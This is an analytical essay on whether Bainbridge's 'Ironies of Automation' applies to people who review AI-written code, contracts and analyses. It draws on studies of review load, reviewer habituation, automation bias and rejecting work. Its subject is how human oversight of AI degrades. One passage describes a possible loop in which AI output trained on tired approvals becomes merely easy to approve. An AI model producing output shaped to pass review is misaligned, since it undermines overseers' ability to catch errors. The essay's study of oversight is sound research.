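# Where the comparison with monitoring a plant or cockpit fails for people who review AI-written work

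## What did Bainbridge argue, and how did it reach reviewers of AI work?

Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) is a five-page paper about people who supervise automatic machinery. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about process control, the work of keeping a continuous physical process, such as a chemical reaction, within set limits. She argued that automating a plant leaves its staff with the job of supervising it, and then makes them unfit for that job. In the last few years, researchers and software practitioners have applied her argument to people who check code, documents and research written by AI systems. These reviewers work under different conditions from plant staff, so the argument may be weaker or stronger in their case.

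An operator is a person who supervises an automatically controlled plant, aircraft or similar physical process. In a chemical works of the early 1980s, the operator sat in a control room facing panels of instruments, and perhaps a computer screen, while automatic controllers held temperatures and flows near their targets. The operator had little to do for much of a shift. When something went wrong, an alarm sounded, and the operator had to find the fault while the reaction continued, and either call a more experienced colleague or take the controls.

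A programmer in 2026 may spend the day differently, reviewing code written by an AI agent (an AI system that carries out many steps by itself, such as editing files or using websites). The agent has opened a pull request, which is a proposed change to a software project that someone reviews before it joins the main code. The programmer reads the altered lines and sees that the automatic tests have passed. She can approve the change, ask for another version or turn it down, and there is no equipment that could overheat while she decides. She is a reviewer, meaning a person who decides whether to accept, change or reject a piece of AI-written work. A lawyer checking an AI-drafted contract and a scientist checking an AI-written analysis are also reviewers.

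Reviewing AI-written work is now ordinary in software. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025) describes coding agents producing pull requests at scale and lists the burden on human reviewers among the problems that need research. *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (2025) reports the company's survey of 132 of its own engineers and researchers about their use of Claude, its AI model. More than half said they could "fully delegate" no more than a fifth of their work to Claude, and engineers described actively checking its output, especially when the stakes were high. Some feared losing technical depth and becoming less able to supervise what Claude produced. The respondents work for the company that sells Claude and were reporting on themselves, so the survey is evidence that some worry about losing skills, but it doesn't measure whether they have. *The End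 of Code Review* (2026), a position paper, argues more bluntly that reviewers approve agent-written code because it looks correct, the tests pass, and real scrutiny takes too much effort. It proposes having another agent do the reviewing and involving people only when an agent flags uncertainty or a change exceeds a set level of risk.

### What automation leaves to the operator

Bainbridge wrote after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in the United States. Investigators found that operator errors had contributed to the accident. Strauch recounts in *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years* (2017) that managers, designers and regulators then called for removing human operators from such systems. Bainbridge's paper was one of several that explained why removing them would make matters worse.

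Bainbridge defined an irony as a combination of circumstances whose result is the direct opposite of what one might expect. Designers who distrust operators try to remove them from the system, but the designers' own errors can be a major source of operating problems. Operators are also left with the tasks that designers don't know how to automate. Bainbridge called these "an arbitrary collection of tasks" and noted that designers may have given little thought to supporting the person who has to do them.

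The work left to people is monitoring and takeover. Monitoring means checking that the automatic system works correctly, and takeover means taking direct control of a running process because the automatic control has failed. Bainbridge discussed takeover first, since much of what makes people unfit to take over also makes them unfit to monitor.

Bainbridge began with manual skill, using the example of moving a process from one steady level to another. An experienced operator does this with very few actions, and the output moves smoothly to its new level. An inexperienced operator makes the output swing above and below the target. Experienced operators can judge how far to turn a control and when, but this skill fades without use. A former expert who has spent a long time watching an automatic plant may therefore have become an inexperienced operator, who has to wait and see what each action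 does and cannot easily tell whether an odd reading comes from the fault or from a misjudged correction. People also seldom take over a plant that is running properly, so these operators usually need more skill than average despite being out of practice.

One step in this reasoning is less well supported than the rest. The studies that Bainbridge cites here compared experienced operators with inexperienced ones. Physical skills generally deteriorate when people do not use them, and she infers from this that a long period of monitoring turns an experienced operator into an inexperienced one.

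Finding a fault takes knowledge as well as manual skill. An operator who has learned a plant by running it knows how the process can behave, and uses that knowledge to devise a strategy when something unfamiliar happens. People recall such knowledge efficiently only if they use it often. Bainbridge compared unused knowledge to a subject someone passed an exam in at school and has not thought about since. People also acquire this knowledge only by acting and seeing the results, so they retain little from classroom teaching without practice. She mentioned a concern, already current in 1983, that automated plants depended on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations of operators would not have.

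Even an expert in full practice also needs a picture of what this particular plant is doing now, which Bainbridge called working storage. It consists of predictions and decisions the operator has already made about the process and will use in making the next ones. Raw readings matter much less. Building this picture takes time, so manual operators would sometimes come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for the process. An operator called by an alarm to a failing plant doesn't have that time, and anyone who must act at once has to act on minimum information. Strauch describes an experiment by Wickens and Kessel that is consistent with this. People who controlled a system by hand detected its failures better than people who monitored an automatic version.

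Bainbridge argued that these problems remain even if the operator only has to watch and call a supervisor when something looks wrong, because the supervisor will be out of practice too. An unskilled watcher would not solve this either because, as Hollnagel and Dekker put it in *The ironies of 'human factors'* (2024), such a person would not know what to look at or look for. Watching is also hard in itself. Bainbridge cited the psychologist Norman Mackworth's studies of vigilance, published in 1950, for the finding that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. An automatic alarm therefore has to catch rare faults, and then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Managers had tried to force attention by making operators keep a log, but she observed that this did not work because "people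 can write down numbers without noticing what they are".

Bainbridge called the last difficulty more serious. Plant owners install automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that it is doing the job well. Where designers can specify the decisions completely, a computer makes them faster than a person, weighs more variables and applies more exact criteria, so nobody can verify them as they happen. The operator can at best judge whether they look acceptable. But if the computer has the job because human judgement is inadequate for it, the operator has no good basis for deciding what is acceptable. Bainbridge concluded that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task".

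She also discussed morale, though her main argument doesn't depend on it. At one plant she knew, managers had to stay during the night shift because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual. She said that supervising an automatic plant is boring but responsible work, and that it gives people no chance to acquire or keep the qualities the responsibility demands. She summarized her main argument in the paradox that automation gives the operator "a task which is only possible for someone who is in on-line control", meaning someone who is running the process directly.

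### Four premises and one conclusion

Bainbridge ran these points together in less than two pages of print. They separate into four premises, and she had different grounds for each.

| Premise | What it claims | What Bainbridge rested it on |
|---|---|---|
| Skill premise | The knowledge needed to supervise a task comes from doing it and fades without practice. | Comparisons of experienced and inexperienced operators; general facts about memory and practice |
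| Awareness premise | Someone who is not doing the work lacks a current picture of it, which takes time to rebuild. | Her own earlier work on operators; their habit of arriving early |
| Attention premise | People cannot keep watching effectively for faults that rarely occur. | Mackworth's vigilance studies |
| Superiority premise | The owners installed the machine because it does the job better, so the person cannot properly check its decisions. | Reasoning alone |

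Each of the four premises is a separate reason to expect the supervisor to fail, so if one is false, the other three remain. Suppose a plant gives its operators an hour of manual control in every shift, enough to keep them skilled. They will still stop noticing rare faults on quiet instruments. If the plant instead installs a perfect alarm, the person who answers it still won't know what the process has been doing for the past two hours, and may not have touched the controls for months. Even if the superiority premise were false, and the automatic controller were no better than a good operator, the person overseeing it would still be out of practice and inattentive.

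To show that Bainbridge's conclusion doesn't apply to reviewers at all, a critic must therefore answer all four of its premises, because a defender needs only one that applies strongly enough to make reviewing unreliable. The conclusion could also hold more weakly for reviewers than it did in a plant, or for different reasons.

How strongly one premise applies depends partly on the others. A person who has lost the feel of a process also monitors it less well, because monitoring requires knowing what correct behaviour looks like, and in some batch processes the correct values change from minute to minute. Greater reliability worsens several of the problems at once, because faults and chances to practise both become rarer. Frequent alarms, by contrast, give operators plenty of experience in controlling and thinking about the process. Bainbridge therefore concluded that the most successful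 automated systems may need the greatest investment in training their operators, which she called perhaps the final irony.

Later researchers studied automation bias, another weakness, which her paper does not name. It is the tendency to follow a machine's wrong advice or to miss what the machine fails to flag. Strauch counts this research among the work that shows Bainbridge's influence, but the claim that people have this bias is separate from the attention premise. An alert person who is reading closely can still accept a bad recommendation because a machine made it.

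### Her own list of conditions

Bainbridge did not claim that the problem is equally bad everywhere. Before discussing remedies she wrote that the right recommendation in any particular case would depend on:

- the size and complexity of the process
- how fast the process changes
- how quickly and how often the process or its automatic control fails
- how much the product and the environment vary
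- how simple it is to shut the process down, and what that costs
- the qualities of the operator

Bainbridge noted that some failures, for example in a pressurised water reactor, unfold within seconds, too fast for even a skilled and alert person to respond. She thought that such plants need a reliable automatic response, and that they should not be built if engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. When a failure is somewhat slower, a highly practised operator may be able to gain time with responses rehearsed on a simulator. If the process can safely be left for several minutes, the operator can work out what is happening before acting. Where shutdown is simple and cheap, she recommended that the plant shut down automatically so that nobody has to take over.

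Operators could maintain their skills by taking hands-on control for a short period in each shift or, failing that, by practicing on a simulator, but no simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has foreseen. Operators who may meet such faults also need practice in general problem-solving strategies. Bainbridge found it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then rely on them to supply the intelligence when the instructions don't cover a problem.

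So Bainbridge expected the difficulty to vary with the setting, and she closed by remarking that people free of time pressure can be impressive problem solvers. She did not discuss reviewers working at a desk, and nearly every factor she listed is different for them. Checking her argument against those differences applies her own method.

### From the control room to the desk

The paper spread widely long before anyone applied it to chatbots. It came out again as a book chapter in 1987. By November 2016, according to Strauch, Google Scholar listed 1,800 works that cited it, against 564 for Wiener and Curry's 1980 paper on flight-deck automation, which had raised some of the same concerns three years earlier. Bainbridge has since said of her paper, "This was written before I had a personal computer", a comment that Reinbold quotes in *Ironies of Agentic AI* (2025), an essay applying the paper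 to AI agents.

In *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023), the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley wrote that many of Bainbridge's ironies "equally apply" to working with AI. Her reason is that the trouble comes from changing people's role from doing a task to overseeing it, and a new mechanism inside the machine doesn't undo that change. As long as people may have to correct an AI system's deficiencies, she argued, they will face lost skill, heavier mental workload and poorer situation awareness, her term for a person's grasp of what is happening and what is likely to happen next. She had earlier summed up decades of research in what she called the automation conundrum, which holds that the more automation people add to a system, and the more reliable it is, the less likely its overseers are to be aware of critical information and able to take over.

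Endsley then added five ironies of AI. In 2023, she judged that current AI still handled novel situations poorly. Systems that learn and change are harder to understand. They also weaken the habits people use to compensate for a machine's shortcomings, such as paying closer attention when they sense they have lost track. Their biases are hidden even from their developers, and people tend to anchor on an AI recommendation and then look for evidence that fits it, which is one route to automation bias. Finally, fluent language removes cues, such as a statement's source, that readers use to judge how far to trust it.

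All five of Endsley's ironies make the overseer's position worse than Bainbridge had described it. Endsley did not ask whether anything about AI work might make it better. Most of the failures she cited come from aircraft, cars, power grids and drilling rigs, where the process keeps running while the person catches up. She noted that reliance on AI is a danger "particularly in continuous control tasks such as driving or flying", which suggests that it may be less dangerous in other tasks, but she did not pursue the point. Her first irony is also hard to reconcile with Bainbridge's premise that the operator cannot check the machine because it is better at the job. Endsley wanted people to check AI because it was still worse than they were at unusual cases.

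In *Ironies of Generative AI*, Simkute, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2024) dealt more directly with reviewing AI work. They drew on user studies of generative AI, mostly of programmers with coding assistants, to explain why people who expect these tools to save time sometimes lose it. They identify a central cause as the "production-to-evaluation shift", in which the user stops writing and starts judging what the system has written. In one experiment they cite, programmers using GitHub Copilot failed to complete their tasks more often than programmers using ordinary autocomplete, and were no faster when they did complete them. In another study, a participant said that an error in generated code was harder to see because they understood the code less well than if they had written it themselves. Some programmers compared the work to proofreading.

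Unlike Endsley's aviation accidents, these observations are of people checking AI output, but their link to Bainbridge is looser. Simkute and colleagues treat evaluating an output as a form of monitoring, and they aim to show that the new difficulties mirror the old ones. In doing so, they change the meaning of situation awareness. An air traffic controller has to keep track of a scene that will be different in a minute, while a programmer has to understand a text that stays the same. The harm changes too, since much of what they document is wasted time, and a person who wastes an hour on a faulty suggestion has at least noticed that something is wrong with it. In the same year, McCabe, Björkman and colleagues drew a similar parallel in *Ironies of Programming Automation* (2024), based on a small pilot study of novice programmers.

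By August 2026, researchers had applied the argument to AI agents that work through many steps without a person. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argued that "oversight degrades the overseer", because using AI agents wears down the critical thinking, vigilance and expertise that overseeing them requires. They also described a feedback loop that Bainbridge's plant did not have. Developers train AI systems partly on people's approval, so if tired overseers approve whatever reads smoothly, training may favour output that is easy to approve. They presented this as a potential failure and did not claim to have measured it.

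Mitchell and colleagues discussed how AI output differs from that of earlier automation. They said overseers face extra burdens because long texts and programs often have no single correct answer to check against, and because agents generate intermediate steps faster than anyone can review them. But the person they describe is often closer to an operator than to a reviewer. They argued that people have to assess an agent's actions while it runs, because reading finished output cannot reliably catch its errors. They also rejected the objection that users will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines, saying that evaluating a returned document is much less demanding than keeping track of a plan as it executes. Reading a finished pull request or report is a lot like evaluating a returned document. One of their remedies is for the agent to complete a logical unit of work and then present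 all its changes together for review, which turns an operator's job into a reviewer's.

Few writers in this literature explicitly question the comparison. The software writer Uwe Friedrichsen went through Bainbridge's points one at a time in a two-part essay, *AI and the ironies of automation*, and found that most of them fit people who supervise AI agents in office work. In the second part he asked whether the comparison was fair, since a plant operator may have only seconds to act and an office worker usually has longer. He answered that companies expect superhuman output and keep their staff under constant pressure, so the difference is often smaller than it looks, but he offered no measurements of how employers behave. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), which grades the evidence behind its advice on running coding agents, bases its point about keeping up skills on Bainbridge's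 paper alone. It grades this evidence "directional", noting that it is industrial and older than AI, and that "transfer to code review is analogical".

The analogy holds only as far as reviewing AI work resembles monitoring a plant or cockpit, and the two differ in four ways. Reviewers can often set their own pace, and they can reject work without having to take over a running process. Each output they judge is new, whereas an operator watches the same plant every day. An error in a finished text or program usually sets off no alarm. The AI may also be better at the work than any reviewer, including the experts an employer would call in to check it.

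## Does working at one's own pace remove the problem?

If Bainbridge was right that people free of time pressure can be "impressive problem solvers", reviewers should avoid most of the problems she describes, because haste causes much of what goes wrong in her account. Review is self-paced, meaning that the reviewer sets the timing rather than a running process. A reviewer who is unsure about a pull request can leave it open overnight.

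### What extra time repairs

Of the four premises, the awareness premise suffers most. An operator's picture of a plant goes out of date soon after they look away, because the process keeps moving. A reviewer also starts without a picture, since she didn't write the code and may not know why the agent touched a particular file. But the pull request stays the same while she reads it. She can study the task description, open the files that depend on the altered function and run the program, and what she learned in the first ten minutes is still true in the fortieth. She has the time to build up a picture, so its absence at the start is a cost and no longer a barrier. (This holds for finished work. Someone who supervises an agent while it acts has to keep up with the agent.)

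Part of the skill premise also does not apply to reviewing. A reviewer does not have to judge precisely how far to turn a control and when, and she can use trial and error. If she cannot predict what a function will do, she can run it on a test input, look at the result and try another. A wrong guess takes up only a few minutes. She can also look up a rule she has forgotten or ask a colleague who knows that part of the program. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), an experiment on programming with an AI agent, could read and edit the agent's code, run it on their own inputs, ask the agent follow-up questions and run a set of checks before accepting it.

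A reviewer can have plenty of time and still not know where to look. A programmer who has never dealt with two customers changing the same record at once may study a function for an hour without wondering what happens in that case. She has time to look up anything she thinks of, but knowing what to look up comes from practice, so that part of the skill premise still holds when reviewers set their own pace.

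Self-pacing helps with one of the two parts of the attention premise. Mackworth's limit of about half an hour applies to unbroken watching, and a reviewer can take a break when she notices that she is skimming without missing anything. But Bainbridge also expected operators to stop monitoring automatic equipment effectively once it had worked acceptably for a long time. If the first 49 of 50 pull requests are sound, a reviewer has the same reason to expect the last one to be sound, however much time she has to review it.

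Even the premise that the computer is superior is somewhat weaker here, because it rests partly on the computer's speed, and a reviewer doesn't have to check decisions as they happen. She can spend an afternoon working through a calculation that took the machine a fraction of a second. But Bainbridge also argued that human judgement may be inadequate for the decision in the first place, and no amount of time changes that.

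A randomized trial in cardiology gives this hopeful view some support. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* (2026) reports that general cardiologists found clinically significant hallucinations, or invented content that could matter for the patient, in 6.5 percent of responses from AMIE, a medical language model. Cardiologists overseeing the model identified most of its hallucinations, and there were fewer errors overall when they worked with it. In one case, AMIE described an abnormality of the heart muscle that the scan findings did not explicitly mention, which a doctor with time to compare the two texts can catch. The cardiologists also found that AMIE corrected itself when they asked about a hallucination. Because the cardiologists made the count themselves, the 6.5 percent excludes any hallucinations they missed.

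### Who sets the pace?

Friedrichsen doubts that reviewers have time to work at their own pace, because of what employers expect of them. He notes that people under stress decide quickly but analyse badly. If a person has to understand the AI's output before anyone uses it, either she understands it at superhuman speed or the whole process slows to her reading speed.

Suppose a reviewer has six hours a day for reviewing and spends 30 minutes on each item, so she gets through 12. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that pull requests per developer rose to 2.09 times their earlier level at one software company. If her colleagues start using AI and their output rises by the same factor, about 25 items reach her every day. To clear them all, she can spend only about 14 minutes on each. If she still spends 30 minutes, the backlog grows by 13 items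 a day and reaches 260 after 20 working days, which is more than 21 further days of work. Setting her own pace only lets her choose between hurrying and falling behind.

The items may also get longer. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61. If review time rose in proportion, an item that used to take 30 minutes would take 52, and a day's 25 items would take almost 22 hours. That is probably an overestimate, since some of the added lines may be wordier code that a reviewer can skim. Even so, counting items can understate the extra work.

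Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, puts the constraint in general form. Let V be the number of items that arrive in a period, L the time one item needs at the required depth, and C the reviewers' available time. Proper review is possible only if

V × L ≤ C.

In the example, V × L is 25 × 30 = 750 minutes and C is 360, so the reviewer has 48 percent of the time she needs. Some items go unreviewed, or each gets a shallower review. Naito also calculates how long extra staff can postpone the overload. If the load grows at a compound yearly rate g while capacity stays fixed, the load exceeds capacity after ln(s) / ln(1 + g) years, where s is the ratio of capacity to load at the start. At 30 percent growth a year, doubling the number of reviewers delays the overload by 2.6 years. Steady hiring delays it further but does not prevent it, because compound growth eventually outpaces steady growth. Slowing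 the growth of submissions helps much more.

Naito describes the constraint as an uncalibrated hypothesis and limits the argument to high-stakes fields in which anyone may submit work, such as patents, litigation and academic publishing. In December 2025 the Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications, about 2.7 times as many as in November, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. An open-source project that takes contributions from strangers is in a similar position, though its errors may not be as serious. A company reviewing the output of its own agents has more control, because its managers decide how many agents to run and how much work can wait. An employed reviewer's pace is therefore a human decision, unlike the pace of a chemical reaction, but her manager may make that decision for her.

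There is also some evidence from patent offices that careful desk work suffers when an employer allows less time for it. Naito cites research on examiners whose promotions reduced the hours they had for each application. Afterwards they searched less for earlier inventions and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid. Their work got worse even though an application doesn't change while the examiner reads it and no alarm hurries them along. The research did not involve AI, so it is evidence only about the effect of time.

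*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 239 software practitioners in 31 countries, most of whom had reviewed more than 20 AI-written pull requests. Of the respondents, 77.8 percent said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common in their projects, and 57.7 percent called the increase moderate or significant. The researchers recruited through software repositories and LinkedIn, so these percentages may not hold for the whole profession. Reviewers can protect their time by putting off or rejecting work, which an operator cannot do with a plant that is already running. Respondents said they were more likely to do so when an AI-written pull request came without a clear reason for the change, evidence of testing, or a person who would answer for it later.

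### What reviewers did when the volume rose

He and colleagues' study of one company helps show how reviewers respond to a heavier load. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set engineers a goal of doubling their merged pull requests (code changes accepted into the main code) within twelve months. The researchers, none of whom worked for the company, analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Among the 564 developers with at least three active months, monthly output per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, the 2.09-fold increase in the example above. Total volume rose 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so the load per reviewer about doubled.

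The company let a large part of the work bypass its human reviewers, rather than hurrying them through everything or letting the queue grow without limit. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19 to about 84 percent. Human reviews also became less likely to include a written comment. Reviews with a comment fell from about 39 to 21 percent of pull requests, while approvals without one stayed at about half. The median reviewer wrote about three commented reviews a month throughout the period, but their monthly approvals without comment roughly doubled.

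These counts do not measure attention directly, because a reviewer can read carefully for an hour, find nothing, and approve without comment. Still, if reviewers had stayed as careful and the code had stayed about as faulty, their comments should have increased along with their load. The wait remained long for pull requests that did get a commented human review. Before the surge, the slowest tenth took at least 63 hours from the first saved change to the final decision. That figure peaked at 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026.

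However, the quality measures don't show the expected damage. The merge rate went from 91 to 85 percent, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat. The share of pull requests that undo an earlier change fell slightly. Developers were more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository after an AI-written change than after other changes, but they were also more likely to open a new feature, by nearly the same margin. If the company had started accepting far more bad code, reversals and repairs should have taken up a larger share of the work. These results are evidence against the claim that overloaded review soon leads to worse software.

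Still, this evidence is limited. Lenient reviewers would keep the merge rate high whatever the quality of the code. Developers undo a change only after somebody notices a problem, and the researchers had no direct data on defects, outages or how hard the code will be to maintain. He and colleagues conclude that there was no sudden drop in quality, but that they cannot rule out some loss of quality. The AI reviewers may also have caught errors that people would have caught before. In that case the steady figures reflect the combined work of people and AI, and we can infer little from them about how well the human reviewers were doing.

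One of their findings suggests that volume mattered more than any special trust in AI. They compared AI-written pull requests with others by the same author in the same month, allowing for size. After the company set its target, the AI-written ones drew about 9 percent more human comments and took about 20 percent longer to get from first human review to merging. They were also no less likely to get a human review, so reviewers don't seem to have approved them more readily than other code.

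Open-source reviewers may have behaved differently. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 11,429 reviews from seven months of 2025 by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten pull requests from coding agents on the code-hosting site GitHub. The researchers divided the reviews into ten groups by how many agent pull requests the reviewer had already handled. Reviewers approved the change in 27.9 percent of reviews in the least experienced group and 42.4 percent in the most experienced. Comments on particular lines fell by 22 percent, from 1.01 to 0.79 per review, and requests for changes fell by half.

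Reviews also came later. The median time between the opening of a pull request and its review rose from 3.9 hours in the first half of a reviewer's record to 13.5 hours in the second. That interval includes the time a pull request waits before anyone looks at it, so it doesn't measure how long people spent reading. Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that pull requests waited longer and reviewers then spent less time on them as they grew used to approving. The record is consistent with overloaded reviewers who both hurried and fell behind, but nobody timed the reading.

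Better code from the agents could account for part of the change. The developers of all four main agents in the study updated them during 2025, and Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality. As the code improves, reviewers should approve more of it and find less to comment on. The researchers emphasize that the reviewers whose approvals rose most also tended to cut their comments most (a correlation of −0.56). They argue that if growing trust were merely rational, people would approve more but inspect as thoroughly as before. But comments are a poor measure of inspection. A reviewer who reads a flawless change in full approves it and has nothing to write, so improving code would produce the same correlation.

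The comparison with human-written pull requests leaves the same doubt. In January 2025, reviewers in the same repositories approved 30.7 percent of agents' pull requests and 37.8 percent of people's. By June, their approval rate was about ten percentage points higher for agents' pull requests than for people's. This makes it unlikely that reviewers were becoming more lenient about everything, but the change could also have occurred because agents' work improved and people's didn't.

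A regression for each reviewer linked approval to the number of agent pull requests the person had already reviewed, and hardly at all to the calendar date. If better agents were the whole explanation, the date should have mattered more. But the median reviewer contributed only 17 reviews, and each person's experience grows as the date advances, so the two effects are hard to separate. Some reviewers may also have assigned the agents their tasks and learned to describe them better, in which case the code would have improved as the reviewers gained experience.

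When the researchers split each reviewer's record in half, the rise in approval was smaller, from 30.1 to 36.8 percent, and 28 percent of the reviewers became less approving. Yu and colleagues have good evidence that many people changed how they reviewed, but we don't know whether more defects got past them.

### Wrong advice on a picture that stays still

Even if an employer gives reviewers all the time they want, automation bias might lead them to accept a wrong answer. Radiology is a useful place to look for this bias because a scan, like a document, doesn't change while someone studies it, and the radiologist has no process to bring back under control.

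The best-known experiment is in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023). In it, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and assigned each a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each mammogram. The first 10 suggestions were right, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct category about 80 percent of the time. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists were correct about a fifth of the time and very experienced ones less than half the time.

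*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) describes a similar test in which doctors looked for aneurysms, or dangerous bulges, in scans of the brain's arteries. Nine readers assessed 20 cases twice, once with AI marks on the images and once without. In some cases the AI had marked a harmless feature, such as an artery that naturally divides in two. The table shows how often readers still rated those scans as unremarkable.

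| Readers | Mammograms put in the correct category: AI right / AI wrong | Falsely marked brain scans rated unremarkable: without AI / with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% / 19.8% | 63.3% / 23.3% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% / 24.8% | 60.0% / 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% / 45.5% | 63.3% / 63.3% |

The mammogram figures compare good advice with bad advice, so part of the gap may be help that radiologists got from the good advice. The brain-scan figures compare bad advice with none, which comes closer to measuring the harm itself, but each rests on only 30 readings. In both experiments the least experienced readers did worst. Diagnostic Imaging, a trade publication, notes that the 11 inexperienced radiologists in the mammogram study had been reading mammograms for five months on average. Their experience was closer to that of someone in their first year at work than to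 that of a senior engineer reviewing an agent's code.

Wrong advice misled the very experienced readers badly on mammograms and apparently not at all on brain scans. With so few readers, this difference may be chance, but it may also arise because a false mark on an artery is easy to check. A specialist can look at the marked spot and recognize a harmless variation. A BI-RADS category is a judgement about the whole image, so no single spot would settle it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review of AI in medical education, cites research in which people deferred to an algorithm more often when its output was harder to verify. If that is right, extra time should help a reviewer most with errors she can check by looking something up, like the invented heart finding in the cardiology trial. It should help much less when she has to judge whether a program's design is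 sensible or an argument is sound.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, warns against applying the mammogram figures directly to hospitals, because the AI system was simulated. A real product might also be wrong far less often than 12 times in 40. Fewer patients would then get a wrong reading, but radiologists would have less reason to be wary, so the bias in each case could be weaker or stronger. Both imaging studies show that people can follow bad advice about an image that does not change, but neither compared hurried readers with unhurried ones, so they do not show how much a deadline adds to the problem.

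*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025) studied written diagnosis, which is closer to reviewing text, and gave doctors more than one look. They made a second attempt at a diagnosis after seeing a language model's answer, and a third after seeing its reasoning. When the answer was biased, their second attempt was often no better than their first, or worse, and seeing the reasoning did not reduce the effect. The estimates are so imprecise that they give almost no idea of the effect's size (one odds ratio of 46 has a confidence interval from 6 to 5,868). The measure also counts an unchanged diagnosis as a sign of the effect, although a doctor who rejected bad advice would leave the diagnosis unchanged too. And the doctors tended to rate biased answers as neutral or negative, so some of them probably suspected the answers were flawed. The study still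 suggests that another look, with more of the model's explanation to read, does not reliably fix the problem.

Spare time might help so little here because a reviewer uses it when something about an item bothers her. If she already finds the machine's answer convincing, she has no reason to take longer. She could form her own view before looking at the machine's answer and then compare the two, but that would take up much of the time the AI was supposed to save. Bainbridge mentioned an early case of this, a 1980 study by Ephrath in which a computer aid made performance worse. The operators still made the decisions themselves, and checking the computer was extra work.

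## What becomes of the takeover when a reviewer can reject the work?

When an autopilot fails, the aircraft has to keep flying, so somebody must steady it by hand, perhaps before the crew have found the fault. Bainbridge used an aircraft in flight as her example of a process that people have to stabilize because they cannot shut it down. A chemical plant can be in the same position if stopping it is complicated or expensive.

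During a takeover, the operator has faded skills, an outdated picture of the plant and little time, and his clumsy corrections add to his workload. Bainbridge also cited Ephrath and Young's observation that operators need time to switch activities, such as from monitoring to controlling, even when they choose when to switch.

A shutdown spares the operator all of this, which is why Bainbridge recommended an automatic one wherever it is simple and cheap. Rejecting AI-written work has much the same effect. When a reviewer turns down a pull request, the main code stays unchanged and nobody has to take control of anything. The reviewer doesn't have to write a better version on the spot, or even know exactly what is wrong. She can reject the work on a suspicion and cause only a delay, whereas an operator who suspects a fault may have to intervene with rusty skills. This difference weakens Bainbridge's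 argument considerably.

Doing nothing is also safer for a reviewer than for a plant operator. An unattended plant keeps running, but in a project that requires approval, an unread pull request stays out of the product. However, the shutdown Bainbridge had in mind happens automatically when a reading crosses a limit, whereas a reviewer has to find something to object to. Because she can reject the work, she doesn't have to take it over, but she still has to monitor it well enough not to approve a faulty change that looks fine.

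Even when a reviewer spots the fault, rejection works as an easy shutdown only if the work has not yet taken effect, waiting does little harm, and someone or something can redo it.

### When rejection is cheap

A contract has no effect until the parties sign it. A lawyer who finds a bad clause before then can delete it, but afterwards she has to negotiate with the other side. Merging a pull request is less final than signing, because developers can undo the merge. But by then the new code may have sent emails, charged credit cards or altered stored records, and restoring the old code does not reverse any of that. How long a reviewer can still reject the work depends on what it has already affected, regardless of whether it has been formally accepted.

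Waiting does little harm only if people can live with things as they are. Suppose attackers are already exploiting a flaw in a program, and an agent has written a repair. Rejecting the repair leaves the flaw open, and accepting it may break something else. The reviewer then has two risky choices and little time, much like an operator. Most review isn't this urgent, although each extra round of delay causes more problems as queues of AI-written work grow.

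*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) provides some evidence about redoing work. It draws on interviews with 17 developers in July and August 2025 about how they supervise coding agents. Sixteen used agents at work several times a week, and twelve worked for Microsoft, as did the researchers. One developer said that correcting an agent that has gone wrong doesn't get it back on track, so it is better to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again. Nobody could abandon a reactor or an aircraft and start again, but abandoning an agent's run may waste only a few minutes of computing.

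The larger cost comes afterwards. Two participants said that they have to review the code again after every new attempt, because an agent asked to fix one thing may change others too. If a full review takes t minutes, and each attempt has the same independent chance p of being acceptable, a reviewer who judges correctly will spend on average

t / p

minutes before she can accept one. With a 30-minute review, that is 40 minutes if three attempts in four are good, and five hours if only one in ten is.

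Real attempts are not independent. A reviewer's comments should improve the next version, but if a problem is beyond the AI, every version may fail. The reviewer then has to do the work herself, find somebody who can, or go without it. Doing it at her desk is much gentler than taking over an aircraft, but she still needs the skill, which she may have partly lost by reviewing instead of writing. When planning with the agent got stuck, one of Dhanorkar and colleagues' participants wrote the crucial part of the code by hand and left the rest to the agent.

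### The takeover that comes months later

Suppose a team lets agents write most of a billing system between January and June. Its reviewers read each change, reject some and merge the rest. In November the system starts charging some customers twice. An agent proposes a fix that passes the tests, but the double charges continue, and three more attempts also fail. Nobody on the team can explain how the whole program fits together, because each reviewer saw only parts of it and two have since left.

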